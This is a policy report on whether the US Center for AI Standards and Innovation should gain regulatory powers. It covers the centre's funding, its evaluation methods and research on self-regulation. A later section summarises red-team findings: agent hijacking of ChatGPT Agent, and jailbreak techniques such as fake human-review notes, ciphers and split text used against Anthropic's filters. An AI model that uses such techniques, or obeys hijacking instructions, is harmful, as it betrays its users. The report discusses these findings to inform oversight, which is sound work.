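# Should the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) Be a Regulator or an Adviser?

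## What CAISI is and what powers it could have

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is a small office in the Department of Commerce that tests advanced AI models. It focuses on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and looks mainly for abilities that affect national security, such as breaking into computer systems or helping to make a biological weapon. AI companies voluntarily let CAISI's staff examine their models, often before release, and CAISI reports its findings to the companies and other parts of government. It cannot fine a company, block a release or demand access to a model. People in American AI policy disagree about whether it should have these powers and whether companies would keep cooperating if it did.

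The current administration deliberately left CAISI without powers. The Biden administration founded the office in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick restructured and renamed it in June 2025, according to the House Science Committee's *Advancing America's AI Action Plan* (2026). In the Commerce Department's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained that "censorship and regulations have been used under the guise of national security" and promised that such standards would no longer limit innovators. He also tasked the new centre with guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments, which would be an odd task for an office meant to become a regulator. ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation* reports that at an awards ceremony a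 week earlier, Lutnick had said people want somewhere to ask whether anyone has checked a model, and then added, "we're not going to regulate it."

The office took its third name in autumn 2026. An executive order, summarised in ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices*, directed agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", and CAISI became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The duties listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* are nearly word for word those of 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". This report keeps the name CAISI because it is handier.

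### Its place in NIST and its legal basis

CAISI sits inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes itself as a non-regulatory agency. The House Science Committee's *Unleashing the Golden Age of Science* (2026) lists NIST's statutory responsibilities as keeping the national standards of measurement, providing methods for measuring consistently with them, and keeping them compatible with other countries' standards. State and local inspectors enforce those standards, for example by checking the scales in shops. NIST's standards become binding only when someone else, such as a regulator or a large customer, requires them. Congress took the same approach to AI in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which told NIST to write a voluntary framework for managing AI risks.

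CAISI has no statute of its own that sets out its responsibilities, as *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, an article in the AI policy publication Transformer, notes. Those responsibilities rest on Lutnick's 2025 statement and on the AI Action Plan, the Trump administration's strategy of July 2025. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI* counts seventeen tasks for the centre in the plan. The plan is not binding, and the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, points out that it is a "should" and not a "shall". Congress has acknowledged the office mainly by funding it. CAISI also has no general AI law from which to draw powers. The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) found that Congress had enacted no broad regulatory authority over the development or use of AI.

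A secretary set up CAISI by announcement, so a secretary can also rearrange it. According to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, the administration was planning in October 2026 to have three senior CAISI officials report to the White House. Several bills would write the office into law, and one of them (House Science Committee, 2026) would let the Secretary study what "additional authority" the office should have.

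### Money and staff

Press reports give two figures for CAISI's budget, and both are right. The Associated Press (AP) article *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* put it at $10 million a year in November 2026, while Transformer put it at about $15 million.

The $10 million comes from Congress and is a ceiling. The statement accompanying the 2026 appropriation, quoted in Federal Budget IQ's *FY26 appropriations tech funding in Commerce, Justice and Science bill*, sets aside at least $55 million for NIST's AI work, of which "up to $10,000,000" is for CAISI. Transformer also counts half of a separate $10 million loan from the Technology Modernization Fund, which pays for upgrades to federal agencies' technology. The General Services Administration announced the loan in July 2024, in *Technology Modernization Fund announces investments in nuclear safety and AI governance* (2024).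 Its main purpose was to give agencies a standard way to evaluate AI systems before using them. That is narrower than CAISI's present purpose, but IFP counts the loan towards the budget because the work overlaps. The loan covered fiscal years 2025 and 2026, and that period ended on 30 September, before AP wrote its article.

The comparisons with Britain fit this reading. AP puts CAISI's budget at about one-eighth that of the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government testing body that also lacks regulatory powers, while Transformer says the British institute gets almost six times CAISI's funding. Applied to each outlet's own figure for CAISI, both ratios imply a British budget of between $80 million and $90 million. The outlets differ only in what they count as CAISI's funding.

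Staff numbers are harder to establish. Transformer reports that UK AISI has more than three times as many people as CAISI. IFP's costing assumes about $350,000 a year for each technical employee, including overheads. At that rate, $10 million would pay for roughly 29 people and $15 million for roughly 43, if none of the money went on computing time. This estimate excludes guest researchers and staff on loan from other agencies. For fiscal 2027 the administration has asked Congress for $27 million, and the request includes 34 new AI posts at NIST. IFP estimates that about $26 million would support a minimal version of the centre and that doing everything in the Action Plan would take $84 million.

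### How a pre-deployment evaluation works

A pre-deployment evaluation is a test of a model by outsiders before the developer releases it to customers. AP contrasts CAISI with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, which crash-tests cars, publishes the data and sets safety standards. Anybody can buy a car to test, but an unreleased model exists only on computers that the developer controls, so outsiders need either the developer's permission or a law that gives them access.

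Access to a chat window alone would be of little use to testers. They need to run the same task many times, to connect the model to tools such as a code editor or a simulated network, and preferably to read the reasoning the model writes out before answering. They also need enough time before the release date for the result to matter. Some tests draw on secret information, and CAISI's agreements allow testing in classified environments, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

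Developers also frequently give CAISI versions of their models with the safeguards reduced or removed, because safeguards can hide what a model is able to do. Developers train their public models to refuse dangerous requests, and often add filters that check what goes in and what comes out. If a tester asks such a model to attack a server and it refuses, the tester doesn't learn whether it could have carried out the attack. That ability matters because users keep finding wordings that get past refusals (known as jailbreaks), and because a thief who copied the model could remove the safeguards. Testers therefore measure what the less restricted version can do, which shows how much damage a failure of the safeguards could cause. They separately try to break the safeguards on the version meant for the public, which shows how easily they fail. In return, the developer gets a free examination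 by people who may know things about weapons or foreign hackers that its own staff do not.

The tasks depend on the danger. For cyber attacks, NIST lists finding vulnerabilities, developing exploits (working attacks that use those flaws) and automating the steps of an operation. For biology and chemistry, CAISI looks at abilities such as predicting and designing biological molecules. Evaluators then go through a slow process of trial and error, because a model's performance depends heavily on its scaffolding, the software around it that lets it use tools and make repeated attempts. IFP stresses that they have to experiment to find the setup that brings out the model's best performance. A low score may only mean that the testers built a poor scaffold.

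High scores need checking too. Evaluators read hundreds of pages of output to see whether the model solved a problem or guessed until something worked, and whether a failure came from the model or from a badly written question. Sayash Kapoor, an AI researcher whom AP interviewed, gives the example of an agent that books a flight correctly but makes a serious mistake along the way, which only someone who reads every step would notice.

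A finding is usually a measurement of how many tasks the model completed with a given set of tools and number of attempts, compared with an earlier model. It can also be a specific vulnerability, such as a jailbreak that works nearly every time. CAISI passes its findings to the developer, who may fix the problem, and experts from other agencies give feedback through a group called the TRAINS Taskforce. By May 2026, CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

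The science behind these tests is not settled, and competent people can disagree about how worrying a given result is. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, CAISI's draft guidance on one common kind of test, opens by acknowledging that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge".

### Five levels of power

An advisory body tests, measures and recommends, but cannot compel anyone to cooperate or comply. A regulatory body can issue binding demands and enforce them with fines, orders or bans. The range of possible powers can be divided into five levels: publishing voluntary standards, testing by agreement, demanding information, compelling access, and blocking a release or fining the developer.

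In a hypothetical case, a company is three weeks from releasing a model. In tests with the safeguards off, the model takes control of a simulated water utility's network in six out of ten attempts, while the company's previous model never succeeded. The testers think the model would let a mediocre criminal do what now takes a skilled team. The company disagrees, saying that nobody was defending the simulated network and that the filters on the public version will stop such requests.

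If CAISI can only **publish voluntary standards**, it has never seen the model. The testers work for the company or for a firm it hired, and the argument is between them and the company's managers. CAISI may have issued good advice. In October 2026, for instance, it and two security agencies published ten practices for incidents in which AI agents act against their operators' rules. According to ExecutiveGov, the recommended steps include notifying the government. The company can follow or ignore such advice, so the government may never hear about the water utility.

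**Testing by agreement** is what CAISI does now. Its own staff have the six-in-ten result. They can press the company to delay, offer to repeat the test with defenders on the network, and alert the agencies that protect water systems, but the company can still release the model on schedule. If CAISI asks for the filtered version to check the claim that the filters will hold, the company can refuse, and it can offer less access next time. According to Transformer, nobody in the federal government or at the companies has a legal duty to listen to CAISI.

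With a power to **demand information**, CAISI could require the company to hand over its tests of those filters. If the tests turned out to be one afternoon's work by two engineers, the company would lose half of its defence. But CAISI could only review the company's tests and would have no right to run its own. The demand also needs a penalty for silence or false answers, since otherwise CAISI couldn't enforce it. An office with this power is therefore no longer purely advisory, even though it has no say over the release.

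**Compelled access** is a legal duty on the developer to let a public body test the model, whether or not that body can stop its release. With this power, CAISI could put defenders on the simulated network and attack the filters itself. The tests might show that the success rate falls to one in ten and that the company was right. But if the law required developers only to provide "the model", a company could comply by supplying the public version, with its refusals intact, two days before launch. Whatever the tests found, the company would still decide whether to release the model.

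**Blocking power** is the authority to delay, restrict or forbid a release. A six-in-ten success rate was enough to start a serious conversation, but to support an order, the finding has to survive a challenge in court. The company's lawyers will ask what success rate the law allows, against what defences, and who chose the number. Fines normally punish the breach of a rule, so someone must first make the voluntary standards binding. They also usually come after the release, when the water utility may already have been harmed.

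Congress could grant these powers separately and to different bodies, so one office could test models and another could decide what to do about them. In 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to block two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. CAISI is part of that department, but Transformer reported that it was only peripherally involved. Congress could also penalize developers for refusing to cooperate without penalizing them for bad test results. Funding would limit any of these arrangements, because the right to test every new frontier model is of little use to an office with enough staff to test only a few.

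Companies may stop volunteering information if it can be used to punish them. In the invented case, the damaging result came from a version with its safeguards off. If the company supplied that version by choice and the result then became evidence for a fine, its lawyers would advise against doing so again. A firewall, a rule that bars one body from punishing a company with information it volunteered to another, would remove that fear. But the enforcers would then have to build their case from scratch with three weeks to go, even though other officials already knew about the water utility.

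## The arguments for and against enforcement powers

Those who want CAISI to remain an adviser mostly fear that companies would tell a regulator less. Those who want it to be a regulator point out that it can't now require a company to show it a model or make anyone act on its findings. Much of the disagreement arises because the first group has in mind companies that already cooperate, while the second is thinking of companies that might not.

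### The case for an adviser

Elizabeth Kelly, the office's first director, argued in July 2024 that it was not a regulator because frontier models were "so new and so dynamic" that it had to be nimble. She was speaking at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, which published her remarks in *The U.S. Vision for AI Safety* (2024). The office had just released draft guidance on misuse for 45 days of comment, and she expected to keep revising the guidance after it was final. A regulator usually has to propose a binding rule, answer comments on it and defend it in court, then repeat most of those steps to change it.

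A binding requirement in President Biden's 2023 executive order shows the problem. Developers had to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a measure of the total computing used, along with the results of their own safety tests. Most models on the market had used about 10²⁵. Kelly was already saying that smaller models kept surprising people on science tests, and that her institute would judge models by what they could do, not only by their size. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which was in charge of the requirement, still had not finished writing its rules.

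Supporters of regulation can answer that a statute doesn't need to contain such a number. Congress could set a duty in law, such as letting testers in and not misleading them, and leave the tests to guidance that CAISI can revise freely. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits*, a forum post in favour of regulation, proposes standards that tighten or relax as the science develops. Flexible standards work for compelled access but less well for the power to block releases, because a company whose release could be blocked ought to know in advance what test it has to pass.

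The best argument for keeping CAISI advisory is probably that this science is immature. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a critique of OpenAI's plan for a federal AI law, points out that there are no agreed methods for evaluating whether a model can improve itself or escape human control, or even whether it can help with cyber attacks and weapons. Several of the plan's legal duties depend on the term "severe risk", which the plan doesn't define. A court seems unlikely to uphold a fine for an undefined risk measured by a method that nobody has agreed on.

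*The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes to handle the uncertainty by requiring developers to show that their models are safe. That is coherent, but if the science is too immature to provide the evidence, the requirement could amount to a ban, even on models that would have done no harm. A better reply is that evaluators learn how to test by testing, so the immaturity of the science is a reason to give them more access.

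Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, wants a narrower adviser than Kelly did. In July 2025 he told an event held by the Consumer Technology Association, an industry group, that the Biden administration had "hijacked" NIST and made it a model evaluation agency. According to FedScoop's *Kratsios*, he wanted NIST to return to standards and the science of measurement, after which industry could run all the evaluations it liked. In January 2026, MeriTalk reported that he backed writing CAISI into law, with standards as its focus. But if CAISI stopped testing models itself, companies would have little to be candid with it about, so his version would give up much of what the argument from candour is meant to protect.

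Kratsios would leave regulation to agencies that already do it, such as the Food and Drug Administration for AI-powered medical diagnostics and the Federal Aviation Administration for drones, according to IAPP's *How OSTP's Kratsios views future of US AI legislation, NIST's role*. Roll Call's *White House holds back on national AI framework specifics* (2026) reports that he also told Congress that misuse calls for accountability and not "blanket restrictions" on the technology. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, sees CAISI's evaluations as a toolbox for these sector regulators. But a general-purpose model doesn't belong to a sector until somebody uses it in one. A model that can take over a water utility isn't a water product, so a water regulator would have no obvious reason to see it before release.

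Another argument for keeping CAISI advisory is that it would be easier for it to stay neutral. If a score can trigger a ban, the company and any rival that would gain from the ban have a reason to contest the score. The James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank, adds that a regulatory choke point will become a tool of political power, whatever its designers intended. But CAISI has come under political pressure even without enforcement powers. Transformer reports that the White House removed Collin Burns, the researcher chosen to lead CAISI, four days into the job in April 2026, and that in June the administration stopped the center from publishing its assessments. The export controls on Anthropic's two models didn't depend on CAISI having enforcement powers either. A law with a defined test and a right of appeal might leave officials with less discretion than they have now.

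Recruitment seems a weaker argument against enforcement powers. Kelly was proud of attracting researchers who could have earned far more in industry, such as Paul Christiano, who helped invent a standard method for training models on human feedback. Some scientists may well prefer a research institute to an enforcement agency. They may also prefer an office that is likely to last, and Transformer suggests that writing CAISI into law would help it hire. Congress could do that whether or not it gave CAISI enforcement powers.

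The most practical advisory proposal, from *Kicking the Tires* (Dean Ball and Kevin Frazier, 2026), is that companies give CAISI two or three weeks with a model before general release. If CAISI found a serious cyber threat, it would tell the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA). If its director decided that a significant incident was likely to happen imminently, CISA could use an existing fund to help likely victims find and fix their weaknesses. CAISI's finding would be useful even if the developer ignored it, because likely victims, such as water utilities, would still be warned.

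Ball and Frazier also doubt that the president could compel testing under existing law. The obvious candidate is the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law for directing industry in emergencies. Biden used it for his reporting requirement before President Trump rescinded the order in 2025. The act's information-gathering powers are mostly for finding weak points in defence supply chains. Making a company hand over a model would be a very different use of them, so a lasting testing requirement probably needs a new statute.

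### The case for a regulator

The first argument for making CAISI a regulator is that it could then set the terms of its tests. A company that cooperates voluntarily can decide which version of the model CAISI gets, for how long and with what tools. CAISI could in theory complain publicly that it had too little time, but the administration would have to let it publish the complaint, and doing so would embarrass a company whose next model CAISI wants to see.

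A careless company can also refuse testing altogether. Ball and Frazier reply that no company wants the headline "AI Lab Bypasses Federal Testing; Cyberattacks Proliferate". Fear of bad publicity probably works on companies with a famous name and large corporate customers. It is less clear that it would work on a new company racing to catch up, and a voluntary system has no other way to put pressure on that company.

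Kelly also argued that industry has its own incentive to be careful because a disaster would set back innovation. But the setback would hit every AI company, including those that had been careful. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, writes that when an industry shares the damage from a failure in this way, individual firms are tempted to free-ride on the efforts of others.

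CAISI's findings can influence the market even though they bind nobody, because businesses can act on them when buying and using AI. Gregory Allen, who interviewed Kelly, imagined a bank's chief technology officer reading her institute's guidance and asking Google or Microsoft whether they follow it. Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role in advancing AI* makes a similar case for a voluntary testing institution, citing the government's finding that models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, had considerable security vulnerabilities. Businesses aware of this could take precautions before building DeepSeek's models into their systems.

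However, buyers respond to risks that they themselves face. A bank will avoid a model that leaks its customers' data, but it has no commercial reason to avoid one that is safe for the bank and also very good at attacking water utilities. CAISI concentrates on dangers like the latter, whose victims are usually neither the buyer nor the seller, so publishing results and waiting for customers to react would do little about them.

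Some people would therefore give a public body the final say. *The case for mandatory pre-deployment safety audits* proposes, at minimum, a defined safety standard, an independent audit before release, authority to block models that fail, and incident reporting afterwards. These requirements would at first apply only to the largest frontier developers. That keeps the burden off small firms, but the largest developers also have the most to lose from bad publicity, and a reckless smaller company might escape both the rules and the reputational pressure.

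At least one developer accepts part of the case for regulation. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, the plan that the Institute for Security and Technology criticised, says that the world needs "more than voluntary commitments". OpenAI has other reasons to favour a federal law, since its plan would also displace state AI laws. A company can also support having a regulator and still tell it as little as possible. Still, the statement is evidence against the idea that any legal duty would make companies hostile.

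### A simple model of disclosure

The argument about candour is easier to judge with a small model. Suppose a company holds some information that the law doesn't require it to share, such as a version of its model with the safeguards off. Sharing brings a benefit B, which might include free expert testing and official goodwill. There is also a chance p that somebody uses the information against the company, at a loss of L. The company shares if

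B > p × L

Suppose that sharing information with CAISI brings a company a benefit of 10 but could also lead to a loss of 50 (both numbers are invented). If the probability of that loss is 0.1, the expected loss is 5 and the company shares. If the probability is 0.3, the expected loss is 15 and the company withholds. The tipping point is the benefit divided by the loss, or 0.2. Giving CAISI the power to fine companies could push the probability past that point even if the company's attitude to safety stayed the same.

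The chance p isn't zero for an adviser either, because CAISI passes findings to other agencies and documents leak. Ball and Frazier warn that companies will stop cooperating if they think it "invites leakage rather than partnership". They want CISA to handle information about models as carefully as it handles vulnerabilities that private security researchers disclose.

A new law could also reduce B. One reason Ball and Frazier give for companies to cooperate is that a voluntary system is the best way to avoid a mandatory one. That reason would disappear once Congress passed a mandatory system. If that reason accounted for 4 of the 10 units of benefit, the tipping point would fall from 0.2 to 0.12.

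Compelled access raises the minimum that every company discloses, but may reduce what companies volunteer beyond it. Suppose testers want to know ten things about each model. A cooperative company tells them eight and a reluctant one tells them one. If a law then requires five, the reluctant company goes up to five, and the cooperative one, on its lawyers' advice, might drop to five. The total would barely change, from nine to ten, but CAISI would know much more about the company it had most reason to worry about and less about the one that had been helping it. Whether that is a good trade depends on which companies' models are most dangerous, and it could be a bad one if the most capable models all come from cooperative companies.

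A firewall, meaning a rule against punishing companies for what they share, lowers the chance of punishment, p. If it brought p back from 0.3 to 0.1, the company in the example would share again. Aviation uses this approach for confidential safety reports, and American law protects some documents that nuclear operators volunteer. The company acts on its own estimate of p, so it has to believe the firewall will hold. A promise by the Commerce Secretary may not reassure it much, because the next secretary can withdraw it, so a statute would be more convincing.

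So far the model has included no penalty for withholding information. If a company that withholds has a 0.2 chance of being caught and fined 40, its expected penalty is 8. That raises the total value of sharing to 18, so the company shares even when p is 0.3. Enforcement can therefore increase candour if it penalises concealment but not companies that report their own bad results. The law must then require the information, at least in outline, because a regulator can hardly punish a company for withholding something it never had to disclose.

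### Research on self-regulation

The chemical industry is a good test of voluntary commitments without penalties. Its reputation suffered badly in the 1980s, above all after an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the American industry's trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme of more than 100 management practices for members to follow. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". Members graded their own progress, and the association expelled nobody for falling short.

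In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members with the rest of the industry, using the toxic emissions that American factories must report to the government. Their data covered 3,606 facilities and about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. Membership grew from 130 firms in 1990 to 160 by 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and calculated whether each facility emitted more or less than expected for its size and line of business.

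Dirtier firms were more likely to be members. From 1990, members improved more slowly than non-members on this relative measure, by roughly a twentieth of a standard deviation a year. After the programme began, the yearly rate of improvement in absolute emissions rose by about 11 percentage points among non-members, but only about 2 points among members.

The finding that members improved more slowly is the less certain one. It lost statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, partly because few firms joined or left during the period. Members may also have reported their emissions more carefully and so looked dirtier than they were. But none of the tests showed that membership helped.

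The industry changed the programme under pressure. By 2002, it had replaced the codes and added a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King later concluded that effective programmes discipline their members through pressure from campaign groups or the threat of government regulation.

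CAISI differs from Responsible Care because its own staff test the models. King and Lenox thought that self-regulation might need explicit sanctions administered by "informed outsiders". CAISI is an informed outsider, but it cannot impose sanctions. Their study is therefore better evidence against Kratsios's plan to have industry run the evaluations itself than against CAISI's present work.

Research on companies that police themselves under a regulator partly supports each side. Government Executive's *Assessing the New Regulatory Regime* (2008) describes Michael Toffel and Jodi Short's research on an Environmental Protection Agency programme. On average, facilities that committed to self-policing had fewer abnormal events that released toxic pollution, and regulators inspected them less. The effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but Toffel and Short found no evidence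 of them among facilities with worse records.

The later paper *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data on sites subject to the Clean Air Act to examine when facilities keep such promises. Facilities did so more often when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had promised without an explicit threat of punishment. Those with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation is useful but can't replace enforcement. This suggests that CAISI should have strong inspection powers but use threats sparingly, at least with companies that have good records. The comparison is limited because these facilities already had to follow binding pollution rules, while frontier developers face few federal equivalents.

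In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite argue that a regulator should combine persuasion with enforcement, starting with persuasion and escalating only if a company won't cooperate. In their example, the steps are persuasion, a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, a temporary shutdown and the permanent loss of a licence. They expect most cases to end in the early steps because companies know that harsher penalties can follow.

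They agree with the advisory side that inspectors who act like tough law enforcers get little information and friendly ones get more, but friendliness isn't enough. In Braithwaite's fieldwork, coal mine safety directors took inspectors aside to point out hazards that head office had refused to pay to fix. The tip was worth giving because the inspector could make head office pay. Other informants talked partly to avoid punishment themselves, and they would not have that reason to talk to an agency that never punishes.

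Ayres and Braithwaite also warn against giving a regulator a drastic penalty but no milder ones. An agency whose only penalty is taking a television station off the air will almost never use it, and the station knows this. The American government is in a similar position with frontier models. CAISI can persuade, other officials can block a model through export controls, and there is little in between. The power to impose a modest fine for misleading testers might help CAISI more than the power to ban a release. However, the evidence for this theory is less rigorous than King and Lenox's. It consists of fieldwork, game theory and a classification of 96 Australian agencies, some of which had enormous powers that they hardly ever used. The classification shows that such agencies exist, but not that they got better results.

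### Regulatory capture

Whether CAISI is an adviser or a regulator, it could end up serving the companies it is supposed to check, a problem known as regulatory capture. An adviser is vulnerable because it relies on the companies' goodwill for access. The Institute for Security and Technology points out that under OpenAI's plan, CAISI would develop its evaluation methods with the firms it measures. The firms have much of the expertise, so excluding them would be foolish, but they would also help decide what counts as a bad result. A regulator has more distance from the companies, but they will spend more to influence it once it can block a release. An established developer may also push for tests that its smaller rivals can't afford.

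Ayres and Braithwaite accept that the cooperation they recommend encourages capture. They propose adding a third party, such as a citizens' group, to watch both the regulator and the companies. Braithwaite writes in *Responsive regulation* that without one, money will capture and corrupt regulation. In nursing homes or factories, the third party might be a residents' association or a trade union. Third-party oversight is harder to arrange for frontier models because the tests can involve classified information and trade secrets. An outside group would need security clearances and the companies' trust to see the results, and getting them might make it less independent.

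## CAISI's voluntary testing agreements, 2024 to 2026

Between August 2024 and May 2026, five American AI developers agreed to let CAISI test their models, although no law required them to. The tests found flaws, which the companies fixed. In 2026, CAISI lost two directors and much of its freedom to publish, mostly because of the administration rather than the companies.

### What the companies agreed to

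OpenAI and Anthropic were the first companies to sign agreements, in August 2024, when CAISI was still the AI Safety Institute. *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute* (Jackson, 2024) describes the memoranda of understanding they signed as non-binding. According to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*, the memoranda gave CAISI access to major new models before and after release. They also covered joint research on measuring and reducing risks, and CAISI planned to work closely with its British counterpart to suggest safety improvements to both companies. Access after release is useful because companies keep changing their filters, and because a difficult flaw can take longer to find than the few weeks before a launch.

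Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed testing agreements with CAISI in May 2026. By then CAISI had renegotiated its two older agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, to match Lutnick's instructions and the AI Action Plan. A spokesperson told Axios that the older agreements were "ongoing and reflect updated MOUs" (*U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety*, 2026). They had therefore continued under a new administration, even as the office's purpose changed from safety research in 2024 to national security and competition with other countries in 2026. If OpenAI and Anthropic had signed only to please President Biden, they could have let the agreements lapse in 2025.

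Axios noted that the three new agreements became public a day after reports that the White House was considering pre-clearance of new models. The timing fits Ball and Frazier's point that companies cooperate partly to avoid a mandate. But lawyers don't usually settle such agreements overnight, so the news reports can't have done much to prompt them. The companies may have known what the White House was considering before the press did.

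The terms that are public allow tests in classified environments and let staff from other agencies take part in the tests, rather than only comment through the TRAINS Taskforce. This lets a weapons specialist judge whether a model's answer would help someone build a weapon, which a computer scientist may be unable to do. It also means that more people in government learn a company's secrets.

NIST described the agreements in its announcements but did not include their text. The announcements also omit how many days CAISI gets with a model, whether it needs a company's consent to publish, and what happens if a company stops cooperating. NIST wrote that developers "frequently" provide models with reduced safeguards, which sounds more like a habit than an obligation. It also reported a total of more than 40 evaluations without listing them, so outsiders can't tell from the total how many were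 of American models or how often a developer changed anything as a result.

Six days after the three new agreements were announced, the Commerce Department's link to the announcement led to an error page, Rozen (2026) reported for Reuters in *Microsoft, Google, xAI security test details deleted from US government website*. The link later redirected to CAISI's home page. Neither the department nor the White House responded to Reuters' request for comment. Nothing suggests that the agreements ended.

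### Flaws in the American models

The best-documented result concerns ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that uses a computer on its user's behalf and can log in to websites. OpenAI gave CAISI's team early access to learn how the system was built, and in July 2025 the team attacked the released version. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers found two new security flaws, but OpenAI's other protections seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined the flaws with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material the agent reads so that it obeys the attacker instead of its user.

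The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let a skilled attacker take over the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on other websites where they had logged in. CAISI's team used ChatGPT Agent itself to help find the flaws. The team reported them immediately, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day.

This is a good result for an office that can't order companies to fix flaws. But the case was easy, because the people at risk were OpenAI's own customers, the repair was quick, and leaving the flaw unfixed would have been embarrassing. A finding that called for a three-month delay to protect a third party, such as a water utility, would test a company's goodwill more.

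Anthropic's experience is closer to that harder test. Its Constitutional Classifiers are filters that look for attempts to get forbidden help from a model, and the people such help could hurt are mostly not Anthropic's customers. CAISI and UK AISI attacked several versions of the filters, before and after release. According to Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), their methods included adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the request, hiding requests in ciphers, and splitting harmful text into harmless-looking pieces. One universal jailbreak, a method that works across many requests, led Anthropic to restructure the safeguards rather than just patch the specific flaw. That probably took much more than a day's work, though Anthropic doesn't give a figure.

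The government testers could do this because Anthropic gave them versions of the model ranging from completely unprotected to fully protected, along with design documents and a list of known weaknesses. They could develop an attack on a less protected version and then adapt it to more protected ones. They could also see the score that the filter gave each attempt, so they knew whether a change in wording had brought them closer to getting through. At critical times they were in touch with Anthropic's staff every day.

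A law could require a company to hand over an unprotected model, but it would be much harder to require its engineers to answer testers' questions helpfully every day or point out the parts of the system they worry about most. Such help is the best evidence in CAISI's own record for the argument that enforcement powers could make companies less cooperative. It doesn't show that the help would stop, since no one has yet given CAISI those powers.

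It is unclear how much of the credit belongs to CAISI. OpenAI separates the two governments' work and attributes more than a dozen vulnerability reports on its biological safeguards to UK AISI. Anthropic mostly credits both institutes together. In *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), NIST attributed the improvements to CAISI's research, done in partnership with the British, and referred readers to the companies' blog posts for details. The companies published those posts on the same day and chose which flaws to describe. They had no reason to mention any CAISI request they had refused or any flaw they had left unfixed.

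Transformer found that more recent safety documents, for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's Mythos and Fable, list several vulnerabilities that UK AISI discovered but none that CAISI did. CAISI may have reported its findings privately, or some may be classified. But it also has a fraction of UK AISI's money and staff, which may be the whole explanation.

### Chinese models that anyone can download

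CAISI did not need an agreement with DeepSeek for its most detailed public work, a September 2025 comparison of three DeepSeek models with four American ones from OpenAI and Anthropic. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, the numbers that a model learns in training, so anyone with enough hardware can run them. The comparison used 19 benchmarks, some of them public and others private tests that CAISI had built with universities and other agencies.

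The largest differences between DeepSeek's models and the American ones were in security, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. When CAISI used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. Agents built on that model were 12 times as likely to follow an attacker's instructions as agents built on the American frontier models. In a simulated environment, hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and passed on users' passwords. The best American model also solved over 20% more software engineering and cyber tasks than DeepSeek's best.

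Lutnick used the release to announce that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. Even so, the following spring CAISI published a result that he was unlikely to welcome. In 2025 it had found that an American model cost 35% less on average than DeepSeek's best model for similar performance. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026) found that the newer DeepSeek model was cheaper than the closest American equivalent on five of seven benchmarks.

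The main finding of that evaluation was that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the best American models. CAISI got this figure by treating models like students sitting an exam. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the chance that the model solves the task is

1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ))

When a model's ability equals a task's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI estimated abilities and difficulties from the results, giving equal weight to cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It then converted ability to a scale on which 200 extra points roughly triple the odds of success. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. The 460-point gap multiplies the odds by about 13, so on a task that DeepSeek's model would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93% of the time. The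 American model most like DeepSeek's was GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

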